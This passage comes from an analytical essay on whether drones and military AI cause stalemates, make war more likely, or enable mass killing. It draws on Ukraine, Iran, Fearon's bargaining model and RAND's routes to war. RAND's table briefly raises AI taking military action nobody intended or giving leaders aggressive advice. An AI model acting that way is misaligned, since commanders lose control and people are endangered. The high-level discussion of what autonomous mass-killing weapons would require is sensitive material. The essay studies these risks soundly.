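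Drones may also kill a larger share of the people they hit. In twentieth-century wars, armies often had about three soldiers wounded for each one killed. The Azov Corps claims to have killed 6,753 Russians and wounded 3,316, or about two killed for each one wounded. Ukrainian commanders quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Soldiers Are Increasingly Dying Instead of Being Wounded* say that up to 70% of Russian casualties now die. Both figures come from the Ukrainian side, whose drone crews may overlook wounded soldiers who reach cover. But the change is plausible, because a second drone can attack an injured soldier and an ambulance can't drive through the kill zone.

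### How much of this is AI

Most of these drones have a human pilot who chooses the target, so the stalemate depends far more on cheap cameras, motors and radio links than on AI. AI software can steer a jammed drone through its last seconds of flight, but a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable that unspools behind it needs neither that software nor a radio link.

Some newer drones do more by themselves. The Hornet, which Ukrainian and American companies developed together, costs roughly $6,000 and can fly up to 150 kilometres. According to CSIS, its software is designed to search live video for military targets, tell them from decoys by their shape, surface and heat, and guide the drone through the final attack. CSIS gives no figures for how often the software makes mistakes. Ukraine also uses AI to help find and destroy Russian FPV drones.

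Ground robots carry supplies to the front, bring back the wounded and sometimes carry machine guns. A person usually steers them remotely. They are still few. By late November 2026, Ukraine's General Staff claimed to have destroyed 3,220 Russian ground robots and 620,013 of the larger Russian drones, nearly 200 drones for every robot. People still plan the attacks, launch and repair the machines, and hold the trenches.

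The think tank CSIS estimates that Russia suffered nearly eight casualties for each Ukrainian casualty in the first half of 2026, up from two or three for most of the war. It attributes much of the change to drones, including AI-enabled ones. However, the ratio is sensitive to error in the Ukrainian figure. Between CSIS's January and summer reports, its total for Russian casualties rose by 200,000 and its range for Ukrainian casualties rose by 25,000, a ratio of eight to one. But the Ukrainian range is 100,000 wide, and if the true Ukrainian increase had been 50,000, the ratio would have been only four to one. The totals also don't show how much of the change came from AI rather than from more drones, better tactics or Russia's loss of access to Starlink satellite internet.

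### Whether drones caused the stalemate

The front slowed down before FPV drones became common. Ukraine's last rapid advances were in the autumn of 2022, and its counter-offensive in the south in 2023 failed against deep minefields, trenches, artillery and attack helicopters. FPV drones were in use by then, but in much smaller numbers, so they can't have started the deadlock, although they may have kept it going.

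In *Military Power*, Stephen Biddle argued that how armies fight matters more than their technology. His article *Back in the Trenches* (Foreign Affairs, 2023) applied this idea to Ukraine by comparing operations within the war. In September 2022, Ukrainian forces broke through near Kharkiv, where the Russian line was thin and had few reserves behind it. The following summer they failed in the south, where Russia had prepared a deep defence. The weapons had changed much less than the defences, so Biddle concluded that the depth of the defence, the reserves behind it and the skill of the troops explained the results better than the weapons did.

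Biddle also pointed out that heavy equipment losses are not new. The British attacked at Amiens in August 1918 with more than 400 tanks, and four days later only a handful were still fit to fight. Armies have adapted to deadlier weapons for more than a century by spreading out, digging in and hiding, and in his view they were doing so again in Ukraine. This part of his argument fits the facts well, since soldiers on both sides have dispersed, covered their roads with nets against drones and moved their headquarters underground.

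Antonio Calcara, Andrea Gilli, Mauro Gilli, Raffaele Marchetti and Ivan Zaccagnini reached a similar conclusion in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), which examines the civil wars in Libya and Syria and the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. They tested the common claims that drones favour attack, help weak countries catch up with strong ones, and end close combat. They describe air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding, in which a drone has to locate its target before air defences locate the drone. Drones did well against forces with weak or badly organised defences, but competent defenders shot them down or jammed them. Even successful drones needed help from aircraft, artillery and electronic warfare units.

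Ukraine's experience with the Bayraktar TB2, a large Turkish drone that costs millions of dollars, supports the argument that air defences and jamming can counter drones. The TB2 destroyed Russian vehicles in the first weeks of the invasion but largely disappeared from the front once Russia organised its air defences better. The argument is weaker for first-person-view (FPV) drones. They fly just above the trees, which makes them hard to detect on radar, and they cost only a few hundred dollars each, so no army can afford to fire an expensive missile at every one. Electronic jamming has stopped many of them, as the argument predicts, but it has not made the kill zone safe.

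The case that drones have brought a real change rests largely on the depth of the zone in which they can hit targets. Most field guns of 1916 reached less than ten kilometres, and their crews usually fired at places where they thought the enemy might be. A drone crew can follow one truck twenty kilometres behind the front and hit it on the move. This puts supplies and reinforcements in danger along the whole route, which makes a breakthrough harder to exploit. Armies have also taken longer to adapt and restore movement. The German army found a way through the British trenches less than four years after the Western Front froze, whereas Russia needed 23 months to cover the 50 kilometres from Avdiivka to Pokrovsk and still did not break the Ukrainian line. CSIS now says AI is "changing the character of warfare".

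Russia's slow progress has other causes. CSIS lists poor training, corruption, low morale and a failure to coordinate infantry, armour, artillery and aircraft. Neither side controls the air over the front, so nobody knows whether a strong air force could destroy enough drone crews, workshops and supply vehicles to make an attack possible. Ukraine also relied on drones partly because it was short of shells, especially in the winter of 2023 to 2024, when American aid was held up in Congress. With enough shells, artillery might have done some of what the drones did.

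The evidence suggests that mines, trenches and artillery produced the stalemate and that drones have deepened it since about 2024. Biddle's evidence counts strongly against the claim that technology alone decides wars. It is much weaker support for the claim that drones have made little difference to this war, because it dates from before both armies were using hundreds of thousands of FPV drones a month.

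### Two wars without a stalemate on the ground

In September 2020, Azerbaijan attacked Armenian forces in and around Nagorno-Karabakh, a region inside Azerbaijan with a mostly Armenian population. It won in 44 days. Azerbaijani forces flew old biplanes over the front as decoys. When Armenian air defences reacted, Azerbaijani forces struck them with TB2 drones and Harops, Israeli drones that circle until they find a target and then crash into it. With the air defences gone, Azerbaijani forces could use drones to attack tanks and guns or direct artillery at them. Infantry still had to take the ground, and Azerbaijani soldiers climbed through wooded ravines to capture Shusha, the town above the regional capital. Armenia then accepted a ceasefire that gave up much of the territory.

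Azerbaijan won a one-sided victory over Armenia in a war that killed about 6,700 soldiers and more than 150 civilians, far below the mass-casualty threshold. The drones were mostly remotely piloted, and they helped Azerbaijan, the attacker. Armenia's outdated air defences struggled to detect them, its positions were often poorly hidden, and Azerbaijan spent more than three times as much on its armed forces. Calcara and his co-authors attribute Azerbaijan's success to these weaknesses and to its skill in exploiting them.

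The American air campaign against Iran in 2026 is a better test of AI in planning. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* (Hiebert, 2026) cites reports by the Wall Street Journal and Axios that American forces used Anthropic's Claude within the Maven system to assess intelligence, plan strikes and work through how a battle might develop. Jungherr and colleagues cite reports that AI-enabled target selection let the United States hit an unprecedented number of targets in a short time.

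The Gulf War of 1991 suggests that a very fast air campaign does not require AI. The American-led coalition carried out roughly 40,000 strikes in 43 days, more than 900 a day, without modern AI. The more than 13,000 American strikes in the Iran war came to about 330 a day, if they were spread over the 39 days in which Iran was firing back. The coalition had far more aircraft in 1991, and air forces don't always count strikes in the same way. In the Iran war, AI may have allowed fewer analysts to prepare targets more quickly.

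Jungherr and colleagues also mention reports of civilian casualties, which increased concern about software that recommends targets. The total number of civilian deaths would not show how many were due to AI, because officers might have chosen the same targets without it. An investigator would need to know, for each strike, what the software proposed, what a person checked, and whether any mistake came from the software or from outdated intelligence. Faster planning can still lead to deaths if there are more targets but no more people to check them.

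American ground forces did not try to conquer Iran, so the campaign is no evidence about whether drones would have stopped them.

### Whether stalemate requires equal rivals

Before the invasion, Russia's economy was about nine times the size of Ukraine's, and it had more than three times as many people. Foreign money, weapons and intelligence have made up part of the difference. Drones have made up more of it, because Ukrainian workshops can assemble them from cheap commercial parts. If the figures from Euromaidan Press are right, Ukraine launched about 50% more drones than Russia.

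A stalemate therefore seems to require rough equality only in the things that stop an advance at the front, like drones, ammunition, fortifications and soldiers. Armenia lacked that equality in 2020. Industrial strength still matters, because both armies in Ukraine need hundreds of thousands of new drones a month, and the side that can no longer replace its losses may eventually give way.

Russia may be approaching a shortage of soldiers. CSIS estimates that in the first half of 2026 it was losing 30,000 to 34,000 a month and recruiting about 27,000. Some of the wounded return to duty, which narrows the gap, and the government can conscript more men. But a battlefield stalemate may not last. The one on the Western Front ended in 1918, after Germany had worn out its army and American troops had begun to arrive in large numbers.

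### How far one war can be generalised

The war in Ukraine is the best-documented stalemate of the drone age, and it is also a mass-casualty conflict, as the stalemate on the Western Front was. But this one war can't show how often drones will produce a stalemate, or how many people would die in the next one.

Several features of the war in Ukraine may not recur. The front is more than 1,000 kilometres long and crosses mostly open country. Neither air force can operate freely over it, allies keep Ukraine supplied, and Russia's government has accepted losses that would probably have led many others to stop. Drones don't guarantee a stalemate where the defending army is weak. In late 2024, Syrian rebels, who also used drones, took Damascus in less than two weeks because the government's forces collapsed.

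The lesson probably applies best to other long land fronts between well-supplied armies, such as the one between North and South Korea. It is less useful for a war over Taiwan. An invading force would have to cross at least 130 kilometres of sea in ships, where troops can't spread out in groups of six, and Taiwan could not count on friendly neighbours to resupply it by rail.

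## Whether fighting with machines makes war more likely or less deadly

The use of drones in Ukraine has not kept soldiers from being killed, because people still hold the trenches. If robots took over most of the fighting, each war might kill fewer people, but governments might start more wars.

### Why cheaper wars leave less room for a deal

The usual way to think about how the cost of war affects its likelihood comes from the American political scientist James Fearon. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), he asks why wars happen when they are costly and both sides would do better to agree in advance on whatever division they would end up with after fighting. An explanation has to show why the two sides couldn't find a deal that both preferred, not only that each hoped to gain from a war.

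Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, and A wins with probability *p*. A's losses from war are equivalent to a share *a* of the territory, and B's to a share *b*. On average, fighting is worth *p* − *a* to A, so A prefers any deal that gives it more than that. Fighting is worth 1 − *p* − *b* to B, so B prefers any deal that leaves A with less than *p* + *b*. Both sides therefore prefer any division between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* to war. Political scientists call this the bargaining range. It exists as long as the states can divide the territory, or compensate each other for it, and don't enjoy gambling.

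If *p* is 0.6 and war costs each side 0.15, the bargaining range runs from 0.45 to 0.75. If robots cut the cost to 0.03 each, the range shrinks to between 0.57 and 0.63. Some deals are still better for both sides than war, but the room for error is much smaller. The table shows what happens if A wrongly believes its chance of winning is 0.7, while B correctly believes it is 0.6.

| Cost of war to each side | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | Possible deals |
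|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55 | 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75 | 0.55 to 0.75 |
| 0.03 | 0.70 − 0.03 = 0.67 | 0.60 + 0.03 = 0.63 | None |

A deal is possible only if the two sides' combined costs of war exceed the gap between their estimates of A's chances. Here the gap is 0.1, so a deal is possible when the costs total 0.30 but not when they total 0.06.

Smaller losses from war can also tempt a government to gamble, even when nobody has misjudged the military balance. Suppose both sides agree that *p* is 0.6, but A thinks B's losses from war are equally likely to be 0.03 or 0.15. B would concede up to 0.63 in the first case and up to 0.75 in the second. A can demand 0.63, which B will certainly accept, or 0.75, which is equally likely to bring agreement or war.

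When war lowers A's payoff by 0.15, the larger demand is worth 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.45, or 0.60 on average, so A makes the safe demand. If robots protect A's soldiers and reduce that loss to 0.03, the larger demand is worth 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.57, or 0.66, so A makes it and the chance of war rises from zero to 50%.

Low losses from war also make threats believable. Suppose A already holds half the territory, worth 0.5. If A's losses from war would be 0.15, attacking is worth 0.45, so A does better by not attacking. If its losses would be 0.03, attacking is worth 0.57, so B has to offer A more or fight.

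In Fearon's model, robots would make war easier to start only if they lowered its costs, which include money, ruined cities and lost trade as well as dead soldiers, all relative to what a government hopes to win. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker, although Fearon recognises that leaders can enjoy the benefits of a war while others bear its costs. A ruler who cares little about casualties gains less from replacing soldiers with machines. Russia's government has continued its war in Ukraine despite losing hundreds of thousands of soldiers, so fear of casualties evidently doesn't restrain every government.

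### Whether people accept force more readily when their own soldiers are safe

Walsh and Schulzke's *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* used a series of survey experiments to test whether drones make Americans more willing to support military force. According to TruePublica's *Drones ‘lower threshold of lethal force’ academic study finds*, respondents were consistently more likely to support an attack by drones than one by ground troops, whatever its objective. They were also more willing to start a conflict with drones than with piloted aircraft. Walsh and Schulzke nevertheless thought the effect might be smaller than critics of drones often claim, and that gender, race, income and age also influenced support for war.

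The comparison with ground troops may exaggerate the effect, because respondents draw conclusions about the mission from the choice of weapon. If a government sends drones, they may assume that the area is too dangerous for soldiers or that the operation will be short. Their answers would then partly reflect the kind of war they imagined. This is less of a problem in the comparison with piloted aircraft, since drones and piloted aircraft both attack from the air.

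People can still object to a war when their own country's soldiers are safe. Johns and Davies ran four survey experiments in the United States and Britain that described Western military action and varied the number of foreign civilians it killed. Support was always lower when more civilians died, and the effect was moderate. A war fought with robots that spared soldiers but killed many civilians could therefore still lose public support if people heard about the deaths.

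Surveys about an imaginary attack don't show what leaders do, but real cases suggest that leaders also respond to the risk to soldiers. After 18 American soldiers died in Mogadishu in October 1993, President Clinton announced within days that American troops would leave Somalia. Between 2004 and 2018, by contrast, the United States carried out more than 400 drone strikes in Pakistan, a country it was not at war with. Nobody knows how many of those strikes the United States would have attempted if it had needed to send pilots or commandos.

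In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that American operations in Libya were not "hostilities" under the law that limits how long a president can fight without congressional approval, partly because American forces faced little danger. Many of the aircraft in that campaign had pilots on board, so the argument depended on low risk, however it was achieved, and an air force fighting a weak enemy can keep its risk low without robots.

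The evidence is good enough to conclude that low risk to a state's own forces makes small uses of force easier to start. It applies much less to wars between strong states, because drone operators are safe only while the enemy can't reach their base or country.

### What happens after someone destroys a machine

A country may be more willing to fire first when the target is a machine, but the other side may be less likely to fire back. On 20 June 2019, when tension between Iran and the United States was high, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large and expensive surveillance drone, but the attack did not lead to a war. As The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) points out, starting a war to avenge a death is very different from starting one over lost equipment. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion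 to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

Political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg calls this pattern "remote-controlled restraint" in *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022). He tested it in wargames with military personnel. As he explained in War on the Rocks, every group faced a crisis in which an enemy had shot down an aircraft, but some groups were told that it was a drone and others that it had a crew. Players escalated less when it was a drone. Because the scenarios were otherwise almost identical, the wargames are better evidence about the effect of a crew than the Global Hawk case, in which Trump may have had many other reasons to avoid war.

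In an earlier project, *Game of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg argued that drones make conflicts between states more frequent but less intense. The two effects could cancel out. If drones tripled the number of shootdowns and cut the chance that each one led to war from 3% to 1%, the expected number of wars would not change. His games measured how players responded to an incident, so they could not show how many more incidents drones would cause.

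The restraint also depends on what the drone does, and a drone attack that kills people can bring heavy retaliation even though the drone has no one on board. In January 2024, a militia drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan, and the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response. Iran-backed militias had attacked American bases more than 150 times in the preceding months, and the American responses had been much smaller.

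How a government reacts to losing one surveillance drone is weak evidence of how it would react to losing an air force. It can accept the loss of a single drone because it still has all its other weapons. If an enemy destroyed thousands of drones protecting a country's border, the government might have to choose between giving up territory and sending soldiers to defend it.

### Wars in which only machines die

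In the most hopeful scenario, robot armies fight each other and the losing government gives way before anyone dies. Ancient states sometimes tried to limit wars in a similar way. The Greek historian Herodotus writes that Sparta and Argos each chose 300 men to fight for a disputed plain in the sixth century BC. By nightfall, only two Argives and one Spartan were still alive. Both cities claimed victory, and their full armies then fought.

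A government that has lost its machines still has people, and usually some missiles, so it will compare the winner's terms with what it could achieve by fighting on. Suppose the dispute is about a small island. Sending soldiers would give the loser a 20% chance of keeping it, but the government considers the expected deaths as bad as losing half the island's value. Fighting on is then worth 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the loser does better to give up the island. If the winner instead demands the whole country, the same number of deaths is small relative to what is at stake, perhaps as bad as losing a tenth of the country's value. With the same 20% chance, fighting on is worth 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, which is better than losing everything.

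A side that is losing on the battlefield can still attack the winner's cities. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He argues that nuclear weapons turn it into an auction, won by the side that will accept more risk and damage. A state with many conventional missiles can also threaten cities, though on a smaller scale. Fearon notes that North Korea could bombard Seoul without using nuclear weapons. Iran used its missiles this way in 2026 even though the United States controlled the air.

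The winning side may attack more than machines, because drones depend on factories and on the people who maintain and direct them. If both sides can replace their losses quickly, the obvious way to win is to destroy the enemy's factories, power stations and operators. Armies have always attacked supplies for the same reason, and these attacks would kill civilians and soldiers even if machines did the fighting.

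Even a losing side that wants to stop fighting may not trust the winner, because giving up an island, for example, can make the winner's next demand easier to enforce. Fearon, in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, argues that in wars to overthrow a government, negotiation is often largely irrelevant because at least one side believes the other would break any agreement. The Allies made no serious offers to Hitler and demanded unconditional surrender from January 1943, after which Germany fought on for more than two years. But Fearon adds that long conflicts often end in negotiated settlements, so distrust can't explain all of them.

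Losing a battle between machines could plausibly settle a dispute over fishing rights or an uninhabited island, especially if the winner's demand was clearly limited. The battle would show both sides who was stronger, which might resolve the disagreement about relative strength that had prevented a deal. The threat of fighting with soldiers would still matter, because the loser would be giving way partly to avoid sending its own.

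NATO's war against Yugoslavia in 1999 is probably the nearest real example of a war decided by machines. Yugoslavia gave up control of Kosovo after 78 days of bombing, although no NATO army had invaded and its own army was largely intact. NATO lost nobody in combat, but its bombs killed around 500 civilians as well as Yugoslav soldiers and police. Yugoslavia's government could also give up Kosovo and stay in power, whereas Ukraine seems much less likely to hand over Kyiv because it had run out of drones.

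### Whether AI could stop governments from misjudging each other

If misjudged strength causes wars, better estimates should prevent some of them. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that much writing on AI and escalation neglects this possibility. Algorithms that reduced uncertainty about a rival's forces and intentions would probably support deterrence. In her own chapter, Kreps similarly suggests that very capable AI could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings.

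In his 1995 article, Fearon lists three reasons why governments might expect different results from the same war. Leaders may believe nationalist claims about the courage of their own troops, analysts with the same facts can reach different conclusions because war is so complicated, and each government has secrets. AI could help most with the complexity, and a computer estimate might correct some wishful thinking, but it can't take account of a weapon the other side has kept secret.

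Governments often have reasons to keep such secrets even when disclosure might prevent a war. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. Japan's chief of staff thought an immediate attack would give his country an even chance. According to Fearon, Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew more about its own recently reformed army. If Japan had simply announced how good its army was, the Russians would have had no reason to believe it. Revealing its plans in detail would have helped Russia counter them.

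Military software makes this problem worse. A government can parade its missiles, but it can't demonstrate a method of hacking the enemy's radar without helping the enemy repair the flaw. Governments can also still bluff. In July 1914, Germany's leaders discounted Russian warnings, and the foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Better analysis would not have shown for certain whether the warnings were sincere, because a bluffing government would have sent the same ones.

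AI forecasts of war are also hard to evaluate because, as with warnings of a surprise nuclear attack, there are too few real cases to check them against. In a 2025 chapter, Fearon warns that leaders may therefore be unable to tell an improved forecast from a badly misleading one. And no forecaster can predict a decision that a general makes by tossing a coin in private.

The size of the improvement matters as much as whether there is one. Suppose each government's estimate of *p* contains an independent error that follows a bell curve, and each government acts as though its estimate were certain. The table shows the chance that their errors leave no possible deal. "Typical error" in the table means the standard deviation of the error.

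| Costs of war, both sides together | Typical error in each estimate | Chance of no possible deal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 2% |
| 0.06 | 0.10 | 34% |
| 0.06 | 0.05 | 20% |
| 0.06 | 0.02 | 2% |

If machines cut the losses from war to a fifth, AI must also cut errors in judgement to a fifth just to keep the danger of war the same. Halving the errors would fall well short. These figures are only illustrations, because real governments don't know the exact size of their errors and can hesitate when they feel unsure. Even so, the optimistic argument requires a larger improvement in judgement than it first appears to.

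CSIS tried to test directly whether knowing about a rival's military AI changes how people respond to a crisis. In early 2023, it put 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience through a fictional crisis between two nuclear powers. One group knew how far the rival had built AI into its forces, and the other did not. In the opening round, each player chose three responses from 24 diplomatic, economic, military and information measures. The groups' choices did not differ significantly, and no player relied on a single kind of measure.

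This is weak evidence that AI doesn't affect escalation. With 15 players in each group, even a choice made by 12 players in one group and six in the other would not be statistically significant by the usual standard. The experiment also varied what players knew about a rival's AI, and did not test whether AI gave them better estimates of who would win. In discussion, the group without this information made more effort to talk to the other side and wanted each side to understand the other's systems, which suggests that uncertainty mattered to them.

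AI can also make estimates worse by helping rivals deceive each other, as RAND's study of four military competitions predicts. A government that trusted its software might then be more confident in a false estimate than it would have been without the software.

Governments could become overconfident without an enemy's help. A sensible government doubts its own estimate because it knows that its rival has secrets, but a precise figure from a computer may make officials forget those secrets. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, describes much hype about what military AI will do. The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that very rapid progress would leave leaders without comparable experience, so they could make large errors while appearing to act reasonably.

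Uncertainty could help to keep the peace if each side suspects that the other has hacked its systems, because neither could then be sure that a complicated attack would work. Fearon thinks this could be "a mild force for peace" if both sides are roughly equally vulnerable. The effect depends on governments doubting their own ability to win, but uncertainty that made each side more optimistic would make war more likely.

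### Six routes from AI to war

In a 2025 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, RAND researchers Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak examined six ways AI might lead to war. A RAND newsletter summarises them as follows.

| Route | How it might lead to war |
|---|---|
| A shift in power | A state gains a large military or economic advantage and sees a chance to attack |
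| Preventive war | A state attacks because it fears that a rival will gain such an advantage |
| Cheaper aggression | War costs fewer lives and less equipment, so leaders are less reluctant to start one |
| Social upheaval | AI disrupts the economy, and leaders attack another country to deflect anger |
| Accidents | AI takes military action that nobody intended |
| Bad advice | AI gives leaders wrong or very aggressive recommendations |

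Burdette and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to trigger a major war directly through any of the six routes. They think leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage attacks, and institutions and human oversight reduce the remaining danger.

Two states can still reach a deal after the balance of power shifts. If state A's chance of winning a war against state B rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the range of deals that both prefer to war moves in A's favour by the same amount, and B can avoid war by conceding more. But B may refuse if it doesn't believe that A has become stronger, and this is more likely when the change is in software. A state may also start a preventive war because it fears what its rival will do once the rival is stronger.

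The drone experiments support the argument that machines make aggression easier by putting fewer of the attacker's soldiers at risk, but nuclear deterrence limits where this applies. A nuclear-armed rival can inflict enormous damage on an attacker, however few soldiers the attacker sends. A weaker country with neither nuclear weapons nor strong allies lacks this protection. Burdette and colleagues could therefore be right about major wars even if small attacks become more common. Some small wars might then grow, since a war's initial size is a poor guide to its final death toll.

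Argentina's military government invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 during an economic crisis, a familiar example for the argument that social upheaval leads to war. Political scientists have searched for decades for evidence that governments tend to fight foreign wars to distract from domestic problems, with mixed results. A government in trouble may prefer to spend its money at home or use its army against protesters. Upheaval can also lead to war more slowly by changing who governs, which seems more worrying. The Great Depression helped bring the Nazis to power, and they wanted war for reasons of their own. If AI caused mass unemployment, it could also bring new leaders to power, and institutions that restrained the old leaders might not restrain the new ones.

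Accidents and bad advice depend more on how armed forces set up their systems. Human oversight protects well against bad advice if officials have other sources of information and time to consult them, but much less if every adviser relies on the same software. The CSIS players expected people to remain in charge, but they weren't choosing between their own judgement and a machine's recommendation.

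Burdette and colleagues' reassuring conclusion is reasonable for each route to war on its own, but the routes can combine. A government that expects an easy victory, faces unrest and receives overconfident advice is more dangerous than one with only one of these problems. The same two safeguards, nuclear deterrence and cautious leadership, work against almost all the routes, so the conclusion depends heavily on both lasting.

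### Forecasts of war between great powers

Some predictions are too vague to check. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, writes in Kreps and colleagues that current approaches to AI will probably lead to "an international crisis (or worse)". He gives no date and doesn't say how serious the crisis would have to be, so even a brief diplomatic confrontation might count.

The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, asked a clearer question in a survey of 357 strategists and foresight specialists in late 2024. In results published in February 2025, about 40% expected another world war within ten years. The survey described such a war as a conflict between great powers on several fronts, but set no minimum number of deaths. The 40% is the share of respondents who expected a war, not the probability they gave it. If all of them had thought the chance was 45%, they could all have answered no.

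In an October 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 1%. These forecasts don't cover great-power wars fought without nuclear weapons, or wars in which nuclear weapons kill ten million people or fewer.

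If the risk has not changed since 1823, Clauset's historical rate of one war on the scale of the Second World War every 161 years implies a 6% chance of such a war in any ten-year period and about 12% in twenty years. The rate includes conventional wars but leaves out most civilian deaths, so it measures something different from either set of forecasts.

These forecasts all predate the 2026 war with Iran, and none isolates the effect of AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of a great-power war in the next twenty years is 10% without military AI and 12% with it. The extra two percentage points could add millions of expected deaths if the war were large enough. But twenty years without such a war would be almost equally likely under either figure, and a single war would not show which was right.

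## Whether autonomous weapons could be used for mass killing

Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers in massacres as well as in battle. Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that they will therefore become weapons of mass destruction. He told the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in an interview with Crowder (2017) that "you can launch as many as you want". That year he and the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which tiny drones hunt down politicians and students.

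### Killing without operators

A force that wants to fly 10,000 piloted drones at once needs about 10,000 pilots. If the drones need no pilots, the main limit is how many the force can afford. Russell (2022), in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, calls such weapons "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction". They are scalable because a force that spends ten times as much can kill about ten times as many people without needing ten times as many soldiers, and selective because software could choose victims by age, sex, religion or ethnic group.

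To be used for mass killing, autonomous weapons have to be cheap, because each will kill roughly one person at most. Factories have to make huge numbers of them, and the attacker has to be able to get them. The weapons then have to reach their victims. Russell thinks they could be small enough for a million to travel as ordinary freight. The software has to recognise people and, for selective killing, work out who belongs to which group.

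The premises about cost and supply have the most support. Ukraine uses millions of cheap drones a year, though people pilot most of them. How difficult recognition is depends on whom the attacker wants to kill. Finding a person is much easier than telling a soldier from a civilian, and an attacker who wants to kill everyone doesn't need to tell them apart. Religion and ethnicity are harder to recognize because they are often not visible. In Rwanda in 1994, killers at roadblocks checked identity cards that recorded each person's ethnic group. Software that classified people by religion or ethnicity from their faces would make many mistakes, so selective killing is a greater danger where a government already keeps detailed records on its population.

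Russell hoped the argument would appeal to the self-interest of powerful states. In 1966, American biologists and chemists warned President Johnson that biological weapons would become cheap and widespread. Johnson's successor, Richard Nixon, concluded that such weapons would make the United States less secure and gave them up. A country that can already destroy any city gains little from a cheaper way to kill people, and it becomes much less secure if its enemies can afford one too.

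### Comparison with bombs, gas and disease

No one has killed large numbers of people with autonomous weapons, so the only way to judge how many they could kill is to compare them with other causes of mass death.

| Event | Deaths | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Gas attacks in the First World War | about 90,000 | Chemical weapons |
| Hiroshima, 1945 | 90,000 to 146,000 | One nuclear bomb |
| Tokyo, one night in March 1945 | about 100,000 | Incendiary bombs from about 280 aircraft |
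| Rwanda, 1994 | at least 500,000 | Mostly machetes, clubs and guns |
| Influenza pandemic of 1918 | 50 to 100 million | A natural virus |

*Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020) gives the figures for gas and Hiroshima, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives the influenza estimate. The influenza pandemic shows how many people a contagious disease can kill, although it was not an attack.

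Kallenborn argues that a large enough group of armed drones could pass any threshold for mass casualties, though he considers drones less lethal than traditional weapons of mass destruction. According to a summary by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, he thinks drone swarms could be like chemical weapons, non-contagious biological weapons and perhaps small nuclear weapons. Drones can't spread from victim to victim as a contagious disease can, so an attacker would need at least a million of the small weapons Russell imagines to kill a million people. An attack that kills 100,000 people is therefore much easier to imagine than one that kills ten million.

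Whether autonomous weapons officially count as weapons of mass destruction depends partly on the definition. Kallenborn cites a study that found 20 definitions in use within the American government alone. He considers three ways weapons of mass destruction might differ from ordinary weapons: how much harm they do, whether they can spare civilians, and how they kill. Armed, fully autonomous swarms resemble weapons of mass destruction in the first two ways, but they kill with ordinary explosives or bullets. The label has legal consequences because the treaties on outer space and the seabed ban placing weapons of mass destruction there.

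States don't need AI to kill on this scale, as Tokyo and Rwanda show. Russell accepts this, and told Breaking Defense that there are "far cheaper ways to flatten a city" than with automated tanks. His argument is about small weapons, and it holds only if they make mass killing possible for people who couldn't do it before, or more tempting for those who could.

### Range, weather and defences

Small drones can't carry much energy, so they can't fly far. A drone with a longer range and a heavier load costs more, as Kallenborn points out, which weakens the claim that the weapons would be cheap. Rain, snow and shadows can hide people from cameras. Jamming is less useful against a drone that needs no pilot, but drones that coordinate still depend on communication that an enemy can disrupt. Walls and roofs protect people from small weapons much better than from large bombs.

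Some of these obstacles make mass killing more expensive without limiting how many people could be killed. If half of the weapons reach the area, half of those get past the defences, and 40% of those that get through kill someone, the success rate is 10%, so the attacker needs ten times as many weapons as in a perfect attack. Shelter, by contrast, makes later weapons less effective than the first ones, because people go indoors once they know about an attack. Spending ten times as much would then kill fewer than ten times as many people.

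Paul Scharre thought the film rested on four assumptions that were "questionable, at best". Mind Matters (2018) quotes them: governments will mass-produce tiny drones for mass killing, no effective defences exist, governments can't keep military weapons away from terrorists, and terrorists can organise large coordinated attacks. A page from CNAS (2017), the American think tank where he works, describes the film as "very much science fiction".

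Scharre has since told 80,000 Hours that warfare between large, cooperating groups of autonomous drones will probably arrive over the next several decades. This is consistent with his earlier criticism, because armies could use such drones against each other without giving anyone the means or the wish to massacre a city. But it makes the first and third assumptions more plausible. If armies stockpile autonomous drones for battle, a government could later turn them on civilians, and thieves or corrupt officials could sell some of them.

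Experts disagree about defences against drones. David Petraeus, a retired American general and former head of the CIA, said in September 2026 that 90% of drones could be stopped but that there was at present "no defence" against swarms (Hauschild, 2026, *Race to build drone swarms could decide Ukraine, says Petraeus*). He was talking about a battlefield and gave no test results for swarms. Still, a large enough attack can overwhelm even a good defence, and most cities have no drone defences.

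Most of these objections apply to an attack on a foreign country that can defend itself. They are much weaker when a government attacks an unarmed minority within its own borders, where range hardly matters and the victims have no air defences. Massacres by governments or militias at home are also more common in recent history than attempts to exterminate the people of a foreign city. On the available evidence, a domestic attack of this kind is the most plausible version of Russell's warning.

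### What would be new

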